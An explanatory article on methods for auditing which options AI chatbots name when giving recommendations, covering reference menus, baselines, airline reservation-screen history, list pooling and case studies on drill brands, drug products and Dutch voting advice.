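# Auditing the options an AI assistant presents against reference menus

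## What an option-set audit is and where its methods come from

An option-set audit tests which options an AI assistant names, and which it leaves out, when someone asks for help with a choice. The assistant may be ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or any other chatbot that runs on a large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to generate text. People may ask it to help them choose between drugs, political parties, doctors or power tools. Such questions are common. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 measurement in which requests for product and service recommendations made up roughly 2% of ChatGPT conversations.

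In *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the request "I am looking for a cordless drill" 40 times to each of six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with web search off and room for up to five brands in the answer. Every answer named DeWalt, Milwaukee, Makita, Bosch and Ryobi. None named Craftsman or Black+Decker, which are both large, established brands. A shopper who reads one of those lists sees five sensible names and no sign that any are missing. Asking again brings the same five, and asking for more brands would probably bring more, but the shopper would still have no way to tell when the list was complete. To notice that Craftsman is missing, the shopper must already have a list from another source.

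An *option set* is the set of distinct options an assistant presents in one answer, here the five drill brands. The *reference menu* is the list an auditor compares option sets with. Malthouse and colleagues drew theirs from Kantar's BrandZ brand data and Statista's market shares, and added brands that appeared in trial answers. They argue for starting from outside sources because a menu made up only of options the models name could never show what the models omit. The *baseline* is the full standard of comparison, which may be a reference menu alone, a menu plus a rule about how often or how high each option should appear, or another set of answers, such as those the assistant gives to a different user. A *run* is one prompt, sent once in a fresh conversation, and its answer. The drill test had 240 runs, and DeWalt's *appearance rate*, the share of runs whose answers name it, was 100%.

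The auditor works from outside the system, sending prompts and reading answers without seeing the company's code, training data or intentions. *Auditing Algorithms* (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, 2021) surveys these methods. Other audits are required by law. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, 2024) describes how the EU's Digital Services Act makes the largest platforms assess their own systemic risks, undergo external audits and open data to vetted researchers. ChatGPT came under those duties on 31 August 2026, when the European Commission designated it a very large online search engine. An audit based only on prompts and answers does without such access, so it can establish which options an assistant names far more easily than why it names them.

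### Airline screens and the rule of 1984

Lists that favour some options are older than the web. American Airlines launched its reservation system, Sabre, in 1960, and by the mid-1970s travel agents across the United States were using it to book flights on most airlines. According to Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms: Research Methods for Detecting Discrimination on Internet Platforms*, American's staff noticed that agents tended to pick the first flight on the screen, even when it was a poor match, and began choosing ranking criteria that suited American's own flights. The staff called this "screen science". The airline's president, Robert Crandall, told Congress that preferential display was the competitive reason for building the system.

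The Seventh Circuit, in *United Air Lines, Inc. v. C.A.B* (1985), explained one such device with a hypothetical case. A customer wants to fly from Denver to New York around noon. Frontier has a flight at noon and United has an identical one at 12:25. United's system adds a 30-minute penalty to Frontier's flight, so it ranks as if it left at 12:30, below United's. The screen still shows the true times, and an alert travel agent can read them. But the screen held only eight flights, and devices like this could push a convenient one onto the next screen, which the agent had to press a key to see.

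In July 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated airlines, barred airline-owned reservation systems from using a carrier's identity to rank flights. Sandvig and colleagues note that the systems' owners also had to disclose the ranking criteria and their weights to anyone who asked.

According to the Department of Transportation's *Fair Displays of Airline Services in Computer Reservations Systems (CRSs)* (1997), some owners adapted by building biased secondary displays, which the rule did not cover. Others could choose criteria that looked neutral but matched their own operations. Apollo, a system whose principal owners were United and US Airways, gave heavy weight to how close a flight's departure was to the requested time. As a result, it listed inconvenient connections, typical of airlines that route passengers through hubs, above better single-plane flights by smaller rivals.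 The department ended the last of these rules in July 2004, under its *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations* (2004). *Enhancing Airline Passenger Protections III* (2016) restored a narrower ban, on undisclosed bias by carrier identity.

The second round is the instructive one for auditors because it showed that a system could obey a rule about its inputs and still produce screens that favoured its owner. Investigators could detect this by comparing the display with the flights on offer. They had the complete menu in the database behind the screen, but auditors of AI assistants have no such database.

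### From fake résumés to search engines

This use of "audit" comes from social science. In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed the audit study to detect racial discrimination in housing. In the later résumé version, researchers send employers equivalent applications that differ only in a cue such as the name, "Emily" or "Lakisha", and count the replies. Sandvig and colleagues proposed auditing online platforms in a similar way and set out five designs. The right-hand column below adapts each design to an assistant.

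| Design | What the researcher does | The equivalent with an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Obtains and reads the algorithm | Obtain the model's weights, which do not show in readable form what it will name |
| Noninvasive user audit | Asks ordinary users what they saw, or collects their records | Ask users to donate their chat histories |
| Scraping audit | Sends repeated queries by script | Send one prompt many times |
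| Sock puppet audit | Has programs pose as users | Create accounts with planned histories |
| Crowdsourced audit | Recruits people as testers | Have volunteers send set prompts and hand over the answers |

Sandvig and colleagues doubted that reading an algorithm's code would reveal much, even if a company disclosed it, because harmful behaviour may arise only when the algorithm runs on particular data. They preferred the crowdsourced design, partly because researchers who scraped sites or ran fake accounts risked liability under American computer-misuse law. Scraping was more common in practice, however. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) reviewed 62 audits of public systems, of which 30 used scraping, 16 used crowdsourcing and 12 used sock puppets. Researchers later used sock puppets to audit YouTube's recommendations at scale.

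Search engines were the most common target, with 25 of the 62 audits. Another 8 examined recommender systems, such as those that suggest songs on Spotify or films on Netflix. One search case closely resembles the airline screens. Benjamin Edelman found in 2010 that Google always put its own service, Google Health, first for health-related keywords. Sandvig and colleagues note that a user with a worrying symptom might have been just as content with the Mayo Clinic and not noticed anything wrong.

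Bandy draws four ingredients of a successful audit from those in the review: a public-facing system, a suspected problematic behaviour, a compelling baseline, and a metric that quantifies the behaviour. The baseline is the standard against which the behaviour is compared. In a Spotify audit in the review, about eight in ten of the artists that Spotify recommended were male. That is a heavy skew compared with the general population, but it could be a small one or none compared with the artists in Spotify's catalogue or those the listener already plays. The figure alone does not establish which comparison is right, and even careful auditors can disagree about the choice.

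Bandy also warns that an auditor can almost always find some metric that suggests a problem, just as a company can find one that suggests fairness. Auditors can guard against this by committing to a metric before collecting the answers.

The drill test has all four ingredients. Malthouse and colleagues suspected that models omit established brands, took a menu from an outside source, and measured how often the brands on it appeared. The test's weakness is that they queried the models through the programming interfaces (APIs) that companies offer to software developers, while shoppers use the chat window.

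### What changes when the system is an assistant

A shop stocks its shelves from a known catalogue, a search engine ranks pages that already exist, and a recommender system picks from the platform's inventory. An assistant, as Malthouse and colleagues put it, generates names when asked, and no one has drawn up a list of candidates. An auditor of Spotify can at least define the catalogue in principle, but an auditor of an assistant must supply a reference menu as the denominator and decide how to treat off-menu options, the names an assistant gives that are not on that menu.

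The answers are also written as prose, so a person or program has to turn them into lists, and errors at that step can look like findings. *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (2026) includes a laptop test in which free-text answers and numbered choices seemed to differ by 16.9 percentage points. However, the extraction program had recovered a product from only 75% of the free-text answers, while every numbered choice was valid. Among the 122 requests where the program extracted a product from all three free-text answers, the gap was 1.4 points, with a 95% interval from −9.6 to 12.3, which is compatible with no difference. Inconsistent names also cause errors, because "Apple iPhone 14" and "iPhone 14" count as two products unless someone merges them.

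The number of options an assistant lists varies from one answer to the next. Rand Fishkin of the marketing-research firm SparkToro had hundreds of volunteers put 12 requests for recommendations to ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI search a total of 2,961 times. Search Engine Journal reported that nearly every answer was unique in the brands it listed, their order and their number. A list of ten will cover more of any menu than a list of three, so an auditor who ignores length may conclude that an assistant offers more varied options when it only gives longer lists.

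In Fishkin's data, the chance of getting the same list of brands twice from ChatGPT or Google was below 1 in 100. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues measured how much the lists overlap. They sent 117 real shopping questions three times each to the public versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews (the generated summaries above search results). They then compared the products in each pair of answers by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of options two lists share divided by the number of distinct options across both. The averages were 0.178 for ChatGPT, 0.287 for Gemini and 0.421 for AI Overviews. For two lists of five products, 0.178 means one or two in common. The true figures are somewhat higher because the researchers did not merge all the variant names.

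This seems inconsistent with the drill test, where the same five brands came back 240 times. The two studies differ in too many ways to say which difference matters most. One asked for brands and capped the list at five, while the other recorded whatever the chat window returned, including specific products.

Web search is another difference, and every auditor has to record whether it was on. The options draw on what the model learned in training, but with search on they can also depend on the pages it finds that day. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues put their questions to ChatGPT through its API, search returned about 37 pages per request, and the answer cited about three of them. ChatGPT's chat window and API, given identical questions a fraction of a second apart, shared on average only 12% of the web domains they displayed. For Gemini the figure was 15%. An auditor who uses the API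 therefore has to check whether the results also describe what the public sees.

### Four claims that need different evidence

An auditor may claim that the assistant omits an option, that its mix of options is skewed, that it treats users differently, or that its answers are unstable. Evidence for one of these claims may not support another at all.

To show an omission, an auditor needs an independent menu and enough runs. Craftsman appeared in none of the 240 runs, so its true appearance rate, averaged over the six models, is below about 1.3% with 95% confidence. For any single model, with 40 runs, the upper bound is about 7%. The five-name cap weakens this result because five brands filled every place, and Craftsman could have been a close sixth each time. The result also applies only to the prompt used. When Malthouse and colleagues described particular buyers and their projects, Craftsman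 appeared in 35.4% of the lists, and when they used phrases from its own marketing, it appeared in 81.3%. The models evidently contained information about the brand, but the bare request did not elicit it.

To claim a skew, an auditor needs both a menu and a standard for how often each option should appear. In the same study's cruise category, the models hardly ever named Disney, which had a BrandZ salience score (a measure of how readily a brand comes to mind) of 111, but regularly named Viking, which scored 70. That is a skew if salience is the standard. An auditor who used Google search interest instead would probably report a milder skew, because across the five product categories search interest tracked a brand's prominence in the answers fairly well and salience did not.

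An auditor can show that an assistant treats users differently without a reference menu, by comparing the answers that different users receive. The auditor does need to know the noise floor, which is how much option sets differ between identical runs. Suppose a man and a woman each ask ChatGPT once to recommend a phone, and their lists share one product in five. According to measurements by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, either of them could have got two lists that different by asking twice. The auditor therefore needs to run each user's request many times and check that the lists differ more between users than between runs for the same user.

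Instability is the easiest of the four to demonstrate, since repeating one prompt is enough, as long as variant names for the same product are counted as one product. Three repetitions will show that answers vary, but they cannot map the full range, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues acknowledge. Instability also does not imply omission. An assistant that changes its list at every request may cover the whole menu in a hundred runs, while the drill lists hardly changed and all omitted Craftsman.

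## Building the reference menu from registers, expert lists and independent search

Malthouse and colleagues could report that Craftsman was missing from 240 drill lists only because they had an outside list of brands. Every auditor has to build or borrow such a list, and its source determines what the auditor can conclude from an omission. A menu is closed when some authority decides what belongs on it and anyone can count the entries. The parties on a ballot are the clearest case, though deciding how often an assistant should name each one requires a baseline. A menu is open when nobody can count the options. For example, no one knows how many estate agents in Warsaw would serve a given buyer well, so any list of them is a sample. Guidelines, rankings and search results fall between the two.

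### Legal registers

Governments keep registers of the medicines, doctors, banks and insurers they have licensed. Everything on a current register is lawful to offer, so the auditor can skip most judgements about eligibility, and an assistant that leaves out an entry has left out a real option. If the assistant names something that is not on the register, usually either that option is unlicensed, withdrawn or invented, or the auditor has failed to recognise another name for a listed option. But a register does not establish that an option suits the person asking, so leaving one out may be sensible.

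The design of the drug study that Sato, Ueda and colleagues published in *Nature Health* on 26 October 2026 reduced that last problem. The Japan Science and Technology Agency, which supported the work, announced it in *AIモデルによる薬剤推奨は特定製品に集中* (JST, 2026). The researchers gave each model an invented patient's disease and the active ingredient to prescribe, then asked for up to three products approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). According to AGI's *I modelli IA tendono a consigliare i farmaci più visibili sul web* (2026), they combined 123 disease-ingredient pairs with 1,440 social and demographic profiles to make 177,120 scenarios. The five models were OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Meta's Llama 4, and Google's MedGemma and Gemini 3.1 Flash. The researchers analysed about 883,000 of the 885,600 answers the design implies.

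The prompts specified the ingredient, so the remaining products differ mainly in name, maker and price, and sometimes in form or dose. A strong preference among them is therefore hard to explain on medical grounds. If the prompts had given only the disease, a drug might have been missing because it was wrong for the patient.

The FDA had approved an average of 5.5 products per pair, but a single product took 97.5% of the first choices on average. An even spread over five or six products would have given each 17% to 20%. The 97.5% figure measures concentration rather than coverage because it counts only first choices, and many answers may have listed one or two alternatives below the favourite.

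*When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots* (Wanjek, 2026) quotes Ueda as saying that the models mostly recommended drugs that were brand-name, highly visible in Google searches and had their own Wikipedia pages. These traits tend to go together, so the pattern does not show which of them matters, if any does. When the researchers told the models to favour generics or cheap products, the choices moved somewhat in that direction but stayed concentrated on a few products. The models could evidently name at least some of the cheaper products, much as the models asked about drills could name Craftsman when the request described the right buyer.

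The models' concentration on certain products would be unremarkable if doctors concentrated on the same ones. The researchers therefore used actual prescribing in the United States as a second baseline, and found that the models tended not to recommend the products doctors prescribe most. According to 24tv.ua's news item *Будьте осторожны с советами чат-ботов*, the models' answers matched real prescriptions in 29.7% of cases and recommended the most expensive available option in 74.5%. A news item is weak evidence for such precise figures, but Deutschlandfunk Nova's *KI bevorzugt oft teurere Medikamente* also reports that the recommended drugs were often not the ones American doctors commonly prescribe, and were usually more expensive.

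The researchers then simulated purchases that followed the models' recommendations instead of real prescriptions. For the ingredients with complete price data, the annual cost of acquiring the drugs rose by about $55.6 million, or 1,019%, which implies an increase from about $5.5 million to about $61 million. The simulation covers a small share of American drug spending, and AGI notes that it leaves out some of what happens between prescription and purchase. For example, American pharmacists can often substitute a generic for the brand a doctor prescribed.

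Actual prescribing is also skewed. *How often do oncologists receive industry payments from competing companies?* examined sets of competing cancer drugs and found that only a minority of prescribers took payments connected with every drug in a set. Most payments were for food and drink. Among prescribers of EGFR drugs, which treat lung cancer, about two-thirds took payments connected with some of the competing drugs but not all. If such payments influence prescribing, an assistant that matched doctors' prescribing would reproduce that influence.

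Registers also go out of date. The models recommended some products that the FDA had once approved but that manufacturers no longer sell. An auditor using an old register, or one that still lists discontinued products, would have counted them as valid. The models also named recently approved products less often. A model that answers only from its training data cannot name a product released after that data ends, so the auditor should report such omissions separately.

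Finally, each menu entry needs every name for the option. In *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of mental-health recommendations, 1,718 answers mentioned the ADHD drug lisdexamfetamine, and 343 of those used only the brand name, Vyvanse. A menu with only generic names would have missed a fifth of these answers.

### Expert guidelines and rankings

A guideline or ranking is shorter than a register because people with relevant knowledge have already selected the options they recommend. An assistant's failure to mention one of these options therefore matters more than its failure to mention an entry in a register, but the audit's result also depends on who made the selection.

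The choice of expert list can greatly change an audit's result. *Cultural bias in large language models' ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines* tested DeepSeek, GPT-o3 and Mistral on 30 clinical cases in which American and non-American guidelines differ. Each model's answers matched the American guideline in 27 of the 30 cases. An auditor using the American guidelines as the menu would have reported that the models followed expert advice 90% of the time, while one using the non-American guidelines would have reported at most 10% for the same answers. In French, the models matched the American guideline in 25, 26 and 24 cases, respectively.

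For consumer products and software, the nearest thing to a guideline is a ranking by a research firm, magazine or review site. The auditor needs to find out who pays the publisher, because some publishers sell services to the companies they rank, and some "best of" pages earn a commission on each sale. Even a ranking free of these conflicts of interest may include only companies above a certain size or be several years old. An assistant's options can closely match a ranking because both favour the same well-known names.

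Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026), in *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, built a menu of 533 brands largely from such lists. They sorted the brands into five tiers by how likely each was to appear on a best-of list. They then put 215 buying questions from 19 sectors to GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each at low and high reasoning effort, for a total of about 37,000 runs including some additional tests. All four authors work for Unusual, a company with a commercial interest in how assistants present brands, and the paper ends with marketing advice.

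| Tier | Main source of names | Examples | Surfaced per relevant query | Surfaced at least once in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Category leaders | Rankings by G2 (software reviews) and Gartner (market research) | Salesforce, HubSpot | 77% | 100% |
| 2. Established challengers | The same rankings | Pipedrive, Trello | 60% | 100% |
| 3. Mid-market | Crunchbase, a company database | Copper, Sentry | 23% | 88% |
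| 4. Specialists | Start-ups that the investor Y Combinator backed, 2023 to 2025 | Logz.io, Wrike | 8% | 52% |
| 5. Regional players | Regional Crunchbase data and national company registers | Pennylane, BrightPay | 3% | 48% |

A brand "surfaced" if it appeared anywhere in the assistant's search queries or in the domains, titles or text snippets they returned. This is a much weaker condition than appearing in the answer. The per-query rates come from a single setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high effort with its own web search, while the last column covers every setting and search tool.

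In the same setting, the model recommended 40.3% of the first-tier brands that surfaced and 12.8% of the fifth-tier ones. Multiplying the surfacing and recommendation rates gives a very rough chance of recommendation per relevant query, about 31% for a category leader and 0.4% for a regional player. A brand can therefore be missing because the search never found it or because the model found it but didn't recommend it. Leaders were mostly lost at the recommendation stage, and specialists and regional players at the search stage. An auditor who sees only the finished answer cannot tell at which stage a brand was lost.

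Small brands gained little from longer answers or longer conversations. On a smaller set of 50 questions, GPT-5.5 mentioned 16.4 distinct brands per run and GPT-5.4 mini mentioned 7.7, but brands in the bottom two tiers were still absent from both search and answer in roughly 96% to 99% of cases. In 750 simulated conversations with GPT-5.4 mini, a second model played a buyer whose follow-up questions mostly asked for more detail about brands the first answer had already named.

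How far this counts as wrongful omission depends on the menu, which is weak in its lower tiers. A start-up from a 2025 batch may have few customers or may have changed its product, and an entry in a company register shows only that the company exists. The tier labels are also imprecise, since Wrike, a work-management company that dates from 2006, cannot have come from start-up batches of 2023 to 2025. Where no outside list existed, a language model drafted the entries and people reviewed them. Jack and colleagues repeated the measurement in the table's last column on about 320 manually curated brands and got the same gradient to within 2 percentage points, so the model's drafting probably did not create the gradient.

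The upper tiers have the opposite problem. Jack and colleagues list G2 among the sources the models retrieve from. If a menu and an assistant both draw on G2, some of their agreement comes from that shared source. Before using a ranking, an auditor can check whether the assistant cites it, and report coverage with and without the menu entries that come only from that ranking.

Regional companies also appeared much more often when the question specified their home region. BrightPay, which makes payroll software for Britain and Ireland, belongs on the menu for a British employer's question, but its absence from an answer means little when the question doesn't name a country.

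### Independent search

Where there is no register or decent ranking, the auditor can build the menu from web search results, but should use a different search index from the assistant's. If both use the same index, a company missing from it will be missing from both the menu and the answer, and the comparison won't reveal the omission.

A mismatch between the assistant's answer and search results is weaker evidence against the answer than a mismatch with a register, because either the answer or the search may be at fault. Search engines tend to rank pages higher when many other sites link to them, which helps older and more popular options. Companies can also buy advertisements and work to raise their pages in the results, and the results change with date and location. The auditor still has to check that each option exists, is available and fits the request.

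Jack and colleagues tested how much the choice of search tool matters by replacing the assistants' own search with two outside services. Exa retrieves pages by similarity of meaning, and Brave is a conventional keyword engine. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at low effort, the Jaccard similarity between the recommendations under its own search and those under Exa was 0.83 for category leaders, 0.75 for challengers, 0.58 for mid-market brands, 0.56 for specialists and 0.50 for regional players. Across several pooled model settings, 14% of the category leaders that surfaced at all did so only through Exa or Brave, compared with 60% of the specialists.

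Jack and colleagues conclude that the assistants' own search misses small brands that other tools would find. That may be right, but the design does not exclude the possibility that random variation and the number of tools could explain both results. In earlier work by Jack, identical reruns of one prompt had a similarity of only 0.50 to 0.61. As far as the two measures are comparable, the figures for the three lower tiers are no lower than that. The study also compared two outside tools with one built-in search. If all three ran equally often and found small brands equally well, a brand that surfaced exactly once would do so through an outside tool two times in three. Rare brands would therefore produce a figure close to 60% by chance.

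An auditor could test whether the search tool matters by comparing the built-in search with one outside tool at a time, giving each tool the same number of runs. A second batch of built-in runs would serve as a control. If that batch finds as many new specialists as a batch of Exa searches, the tool makes no difference.

In this test, the models called Exa and Brave themselves. An auditor building a menu should write the queries or take them from real users, and decide in advance how many results to read. Otherwise the model's queries will shape the menu too.

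### A fixed roster in an open market

An auditor can also treat a list from one platform's search as a register. Żatuchin (2026), in *Who Gets Named*, tried this for people who sell their services locally: estate agents, car salespeople and insurance brokers in Poland, Ireland, the Netherlands and the Baltic states. The roster held 939 people whose public LinkedIn profiles named them in the right job. On 24 July 2026, the day of the LinkedIn search, Żatuchin asked four models with web search 120 buyers' questions, five times each, for 2,400 runs.

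Only 26 of the 939 people appeared in an answer. The paper's title puts the roster's share of what the models named at 0.5%. That figure comes from matching the roster to 128 of 27,293 strings that looked like names, most of which were not people. A detection program that did not use the roster counted 1,876 mentions of individuals, and against that count the roster's share was 6.8%. The program missed almost four in ten of the roster names Żatuchin tested it on, so the true share is probably lower than 6.8%, though well above 0.5%.

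The roster failed most clearly for Poland. None of the 255 Poles on it appeared in the 600 Polish answers, although the detection program found a named individual in 31.3% of those answers. An auditor with only the roster would have concluded that assistants never name Polish professionals. Żatuchin's company, Rankfor.AI, sells measurements of AI visibility, and the finding is evidence against using a roster alone, which is one obvious way to produce them.

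The roster failed partly because it was a small sample of a large market. A sample of fixed size covers a smaller share of a larger market, so a comparison between countries may reflect little more than market size. With the roster, the Baltics ranked far ahead and Poland last, but without it the two were about level at the top.

Every question also named a city, but many LinkedIn profiles gave only a country, so a match could be someone who worked 300 kilometres away. When Żatuchin kept only the people in the right city, the share of Baltic answers with a match fell from 14.0% to 8.5%.

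### Pooling lists and estimating what is missing

Researchers who evaluate search engines have long had the same difficulty. To measure what share of the relevant documents an engine finds, they would need to know every relevant document, but nobody can read millions of documents for each query. They usually solve this by *pooling*. At TREC, a series of evaluations that the US standards agency NIST has run since 1992, many systems answer the same query on the same collection. The organisers merge the top results from each system, often the first 100, into a pool, and human assessors judge every document in it. The relevant ones become the reference list, and the organisers count anything outside the pool as irrelevant.

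Pooling works well for ranking the systems that contributed to the pool, but it can underrate a later system, which gets no credit for relevant documents that none of the contributing systems found.

An auditor can pool options in the same way:

1. Take a fixed number of names from each of several sources, such as two rankings, two search engines and the replies in an online forum.
2. Merge the names that refer to the same option, and keep a note of which sources supplied it.
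3. Have someone who cannot see those notes apply the eligibility rule to every name.
4. Keep the names that pass.

The pool can also include names from the assistants' answers. Malthouse and colleagues added brands from trial answers to their outside lists. An auditor who does this should take the same number of trial answers from every assistant in the audit. If only one assistant contributes, the menu will include the options it tends to name, which raises its score relative to the others.

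The notes on sources also allow a rough check of how complete the menu is. Suppose two people compile lists independently. One has 12 eligible options, the other has 10, and 6 are on both. Together they have seen 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 options. The second list caught 6 of the 12 on the first, or half. If it caught half of all the options that exist, and it holds 10, there should be about 20:

estimated total = (12 × 10) ÷ 6 = 20

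So about four options are probably still missing. Ecologists use the same method to estimate fish populations, by marking and releasing one catch and then counting the marked fish in the next. The estimate is imprecise with lists this short. If the lists had shared seven names, the estimated total would be 17, and if they had shared five, it would be 24.

The calculation assumes that being on one list makes an option no more likely to be on the other, but real lists seldom satisfy this. If the second compiler began by looking at the first list, the two lists might share nine names. The estimate would then be 120 ÷ 9, or about 13, and the compilers would have found 13 different options. The menu would look complete even though the market had not changed. Websites often copy each other's "best of" lists. Even without copying, two compilers will both find the famous options and miss the obscure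 ones, which also increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. The estimate is therefore best read as a minimum.

Other errors make the estimate too high. If two of the six shared options go by different names on the two lists and the auditor fails to match them, the overlap falls to four and the estimate rises to 30. Lists that cover different parts of a market, such as domestic and foreign firms, also overlap too little.

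The check would have revealed the problem with the Polish roster immediately. If the roster is one list and the people the models named are the other, the overlap is zero and the formula has no finite answer. An auditor who sees this in a trial should either stop trying to measure coverage or narrow the question until a list can plausibly cover it.

### Rules for eligibility, dating and freezing

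The eligibility rule should be strict enough that two people who apply it separately arrive at nearly the same menu. It first has to define what counts as one option. "Sertraline", "Zoloft" and one manufacturer's 50 mg tablet could be one entry or three, and the choice changes the measured coverage. In Żatuchin's data, nearly half of the names in Irish answers that appeared to be people were firms named after a person, and Ireland moved from first to third among the four markets under the rule that removed them. The rule also has to state the place, the date, any conditions in the request, and what evidence proves that an option is available.

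*Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* uses a selection rule that another team could repeat. The researchers defined ten drug classes and took the most prescribed and the most recently approved drug from each. The prescription figures came from a 2023 German report covering more than 70 million insured people, and the approvals from the European Medicines Agency up to May 2024. Including a new drug from each class offsets some of the skew towards established names.

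The same researchers set their network location to New York and asked their questions in English. This may have mattered little in their study, which tested how well chatbots explain drugs already named in the question. In an option-set audit it would be a serious fault, because the menu would list European approvals while the location and language suggested an American user.

The auditor should confirm each entry as close as possible to the first run and record the date of confirmation. Recording launch dates also lets the auditor separate options newer than the model's training data. If collection lasts for weeks, the auditor should check the sources again at the end and mark anything that has entered or left the market.

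The auditor should freeze the menu after the trial answers and before the first run that counts, by saving a numbered version and depositing a copy somewhere that records the time. Assistants will still name options that are not on it, which the auditor can sort into eligible options that the menu missed, real options that fail the rule, and names that match nothing. The second group can be large. In Żatuchin's study, for example, some answers about Warsaw drew on car dealers in Warsaw, Indiana.

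Adding eligible options to the menu after assistants have named them raises coverage. Suppose an assistant names 8 of the 16 options on a frozen menu, plus 4 eligible options that the menu missed. Its coverage is 8 out of 16, or 50%. Adding the 4 options to the menu raises this to 12 out of 20, or 60%, although the answers are the same. Coverage of the frozen menu should be the main result, with coverage of the expanded menu beside it.

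## Choosing a baseline when no neutral menu exists

Freezing a menu stops the auditor from adjusting it later, but it does not make the menu neutral. Someone has still decided what counts as one option and, if the audit concerns order or frequency, what should come first. In the Dutch general election of October 2025, for example, 27 parties stood and 15 held seats in the outgoing parliament. A menu of the 15 leaves out every newcomer. GroenLinks and the PvdA, a green and a labour party, ran on a joint list, so they could be one entry or two. Ordering the parties by size favours whoever won last time. A random order treats JA21, which held one seat, the same as the PVV, which held 37, and some voters would call that fair and others absurd.

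### The argument against neutrality, and a reply

The law professor James Grimmelmann made a version of this argument about search engines in *Some Skepticism About Search Neutrality* (2010), when critics of Google were calling for rules to keep search results neutral. He examined eight principles that such rules might enforce, including equal treatment of websites, objectivity and relevance, and found none of them workable as a basis for regulation. A search engine exists to put some sites above others, so it cannot treat them equally. No single ranking is correct, because people who type the same words want different things and the engine can only infer what each person wants. The owner of a site that drops in the results may complain of bias, but another site has moved up, and users may be better off.

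The argument is at least as strong for an assistant, which may name five products out of thousands for a person who has said almost nothing about their needs. If there is no single correct list of five drills, an auditor who reports that Craftsman is missing may only be expressing a different opinion.

When no neutral menu exists, an audit cannot measure an assistant's distance from neutrality, but it can use a declared and defensible standard instead. The auditor should write the standard down before collecting answers, precisely enough that someone else could apply it and get the same score. The auditor should also give a reason for the standard that a critic can examine and reject. The 1984 U.S. airline rule worked roughly this way, banning ranking by carrier identity without defining a neutral screen. Grimmelmann also thought that search engines could do real harm and should not be exempt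 from existing law.

The drawback of this reply is that every result depends on the chosen standard. An auditor can show that an assistant omits options that meet that standard, but cannot call the assistant biased without qualification.

Regulators have mostly not supplied a standard that auditors could use. Terzis and colleagues note that the EU's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act require companies to assess their algorithms without specifying how. The Dutch government, in a written answer to the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2026), named reliability, comprehensibility and transparency as principles for voting aids, but none of these determines how often an aid should recommend any particular party.

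### Elections, where the menu is complete

The official ballot gives auditors a complete menu of parties, but it doesn't determine how often an assistant should name each one. This question has some practical importance. De León, Votta and colleagues describe a survey of 1,220 Dutch citizens in which about one in ten said they were likely to ask an AI tool for voting advice.

The Dutch data protection authority tested four chatbots before the 2025 election and reported the results in *AP warns* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025). It gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat the views of fictitious voters and compared the chatbots' advice with the results of StemWijzer and Kieskompas, two online tools that match a user's answers to about 30 questions with the parties' positions. The chatbots' first choice was either Geert Wilders's hard-right PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA in more than 56%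 of cases, and in more than 80% for one chatbot.

Whether 56% is too high depends on how the voter profiles given to the chatbots were spread across the parties. Al Jazeera's *Don't ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) reports 1,500 profiles and says that the authority asked for the three best matches. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, in *Fact check*, report 200 typical profiles for each party in parliament, or 3,000 for 15 parties. The totals conflict, but 1,500 would also fit an even spread, at 100 per party. Firstpost's *Don't let AI chatbots tell you how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025), relaying a Politico report, says that the authority built the profiles from validated voting aids and represented the centrist parties evenly. An even spread is therefore likely, which implies that the two parties should have come first about 13% of the time. Other baselines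 give quite different figures.

| Baseline | Expected share for the two parties | How many times larger 56% is |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for all 27 parties on the ballot | 7% | 7.6 |
| Equal shares for the 15 parties in parliament | 13% | 4.2 |
| Votes cast on 29 October 2025 | 29% | 1.9 |
| Opinion polls before the election | About a third | 1.7 |

The poll figure comes from Torre News' *Dutch regulator issues AI election advice warning* (2025), a repost of an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT. The source is weak, but the votes cast were fairly close to that figure.

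The chatbots named the two parties too often by all four baselines, but the largest excess is more than four times the smallest. The 13% baseline is the right one for this test, as long as the profiles were evenly spread across the parties and each was closest to the party it represented. An adviser that matched every profile correctly would then name the two parties 13% of the time, however popular they were. Polls are the wrong baseline here because they describe the Dutch electorate, and the profiles were not a sample of it.

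An auditor who wants to know what would happen if the whole electorate took the advice has to reweight the profiles first. Suppose a chatbot puts one of the two parties first for 95% of the profiles that belong to them and for 50% of all the others. With evenly spread profiles, the two parties' share of first places is

(2/15 × 95%) + (13/15 × 50%) = 56%

If a third of the voters belong to the two parties, as in the polls, the share becomes

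(1/3 × 95%) + (2/3 × 50%) = 65%

The fair comparison with the polls would therefore be 65% against 33%. Comparing 56% with 33% mixes the answers to one population with the expectations for another, and understates the skew.

The even spread also gives a rough minimum for the number of errors. Only 13% of the profiles belonged to the two parties, so at least 43% of the answers put one of those parties first for a profile from a different party. Some of those profiles may have been nearly as close to one of the two parties as to their own. Joost van der Burgt, the authority's project manager, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that chatbots can fail to distinguish between parties with similar views.

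Counting only first places exaggerates small differences between parties. If two parties suit thousands of voters almost equally well but one is always slightly closer, an adviser that picks the closest party gives that one every first place. Search researchers face the same problem with documents of nearly equal relevance. *All Eyes on the Ranker* (Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues, 2026) describes one proposed remedy: draw each ranking at random according to relevance, so that close rivals each come first some of the time. An auditor can get some of the same protection by also counting how often the expected party appears anywhere among the three recommendations.

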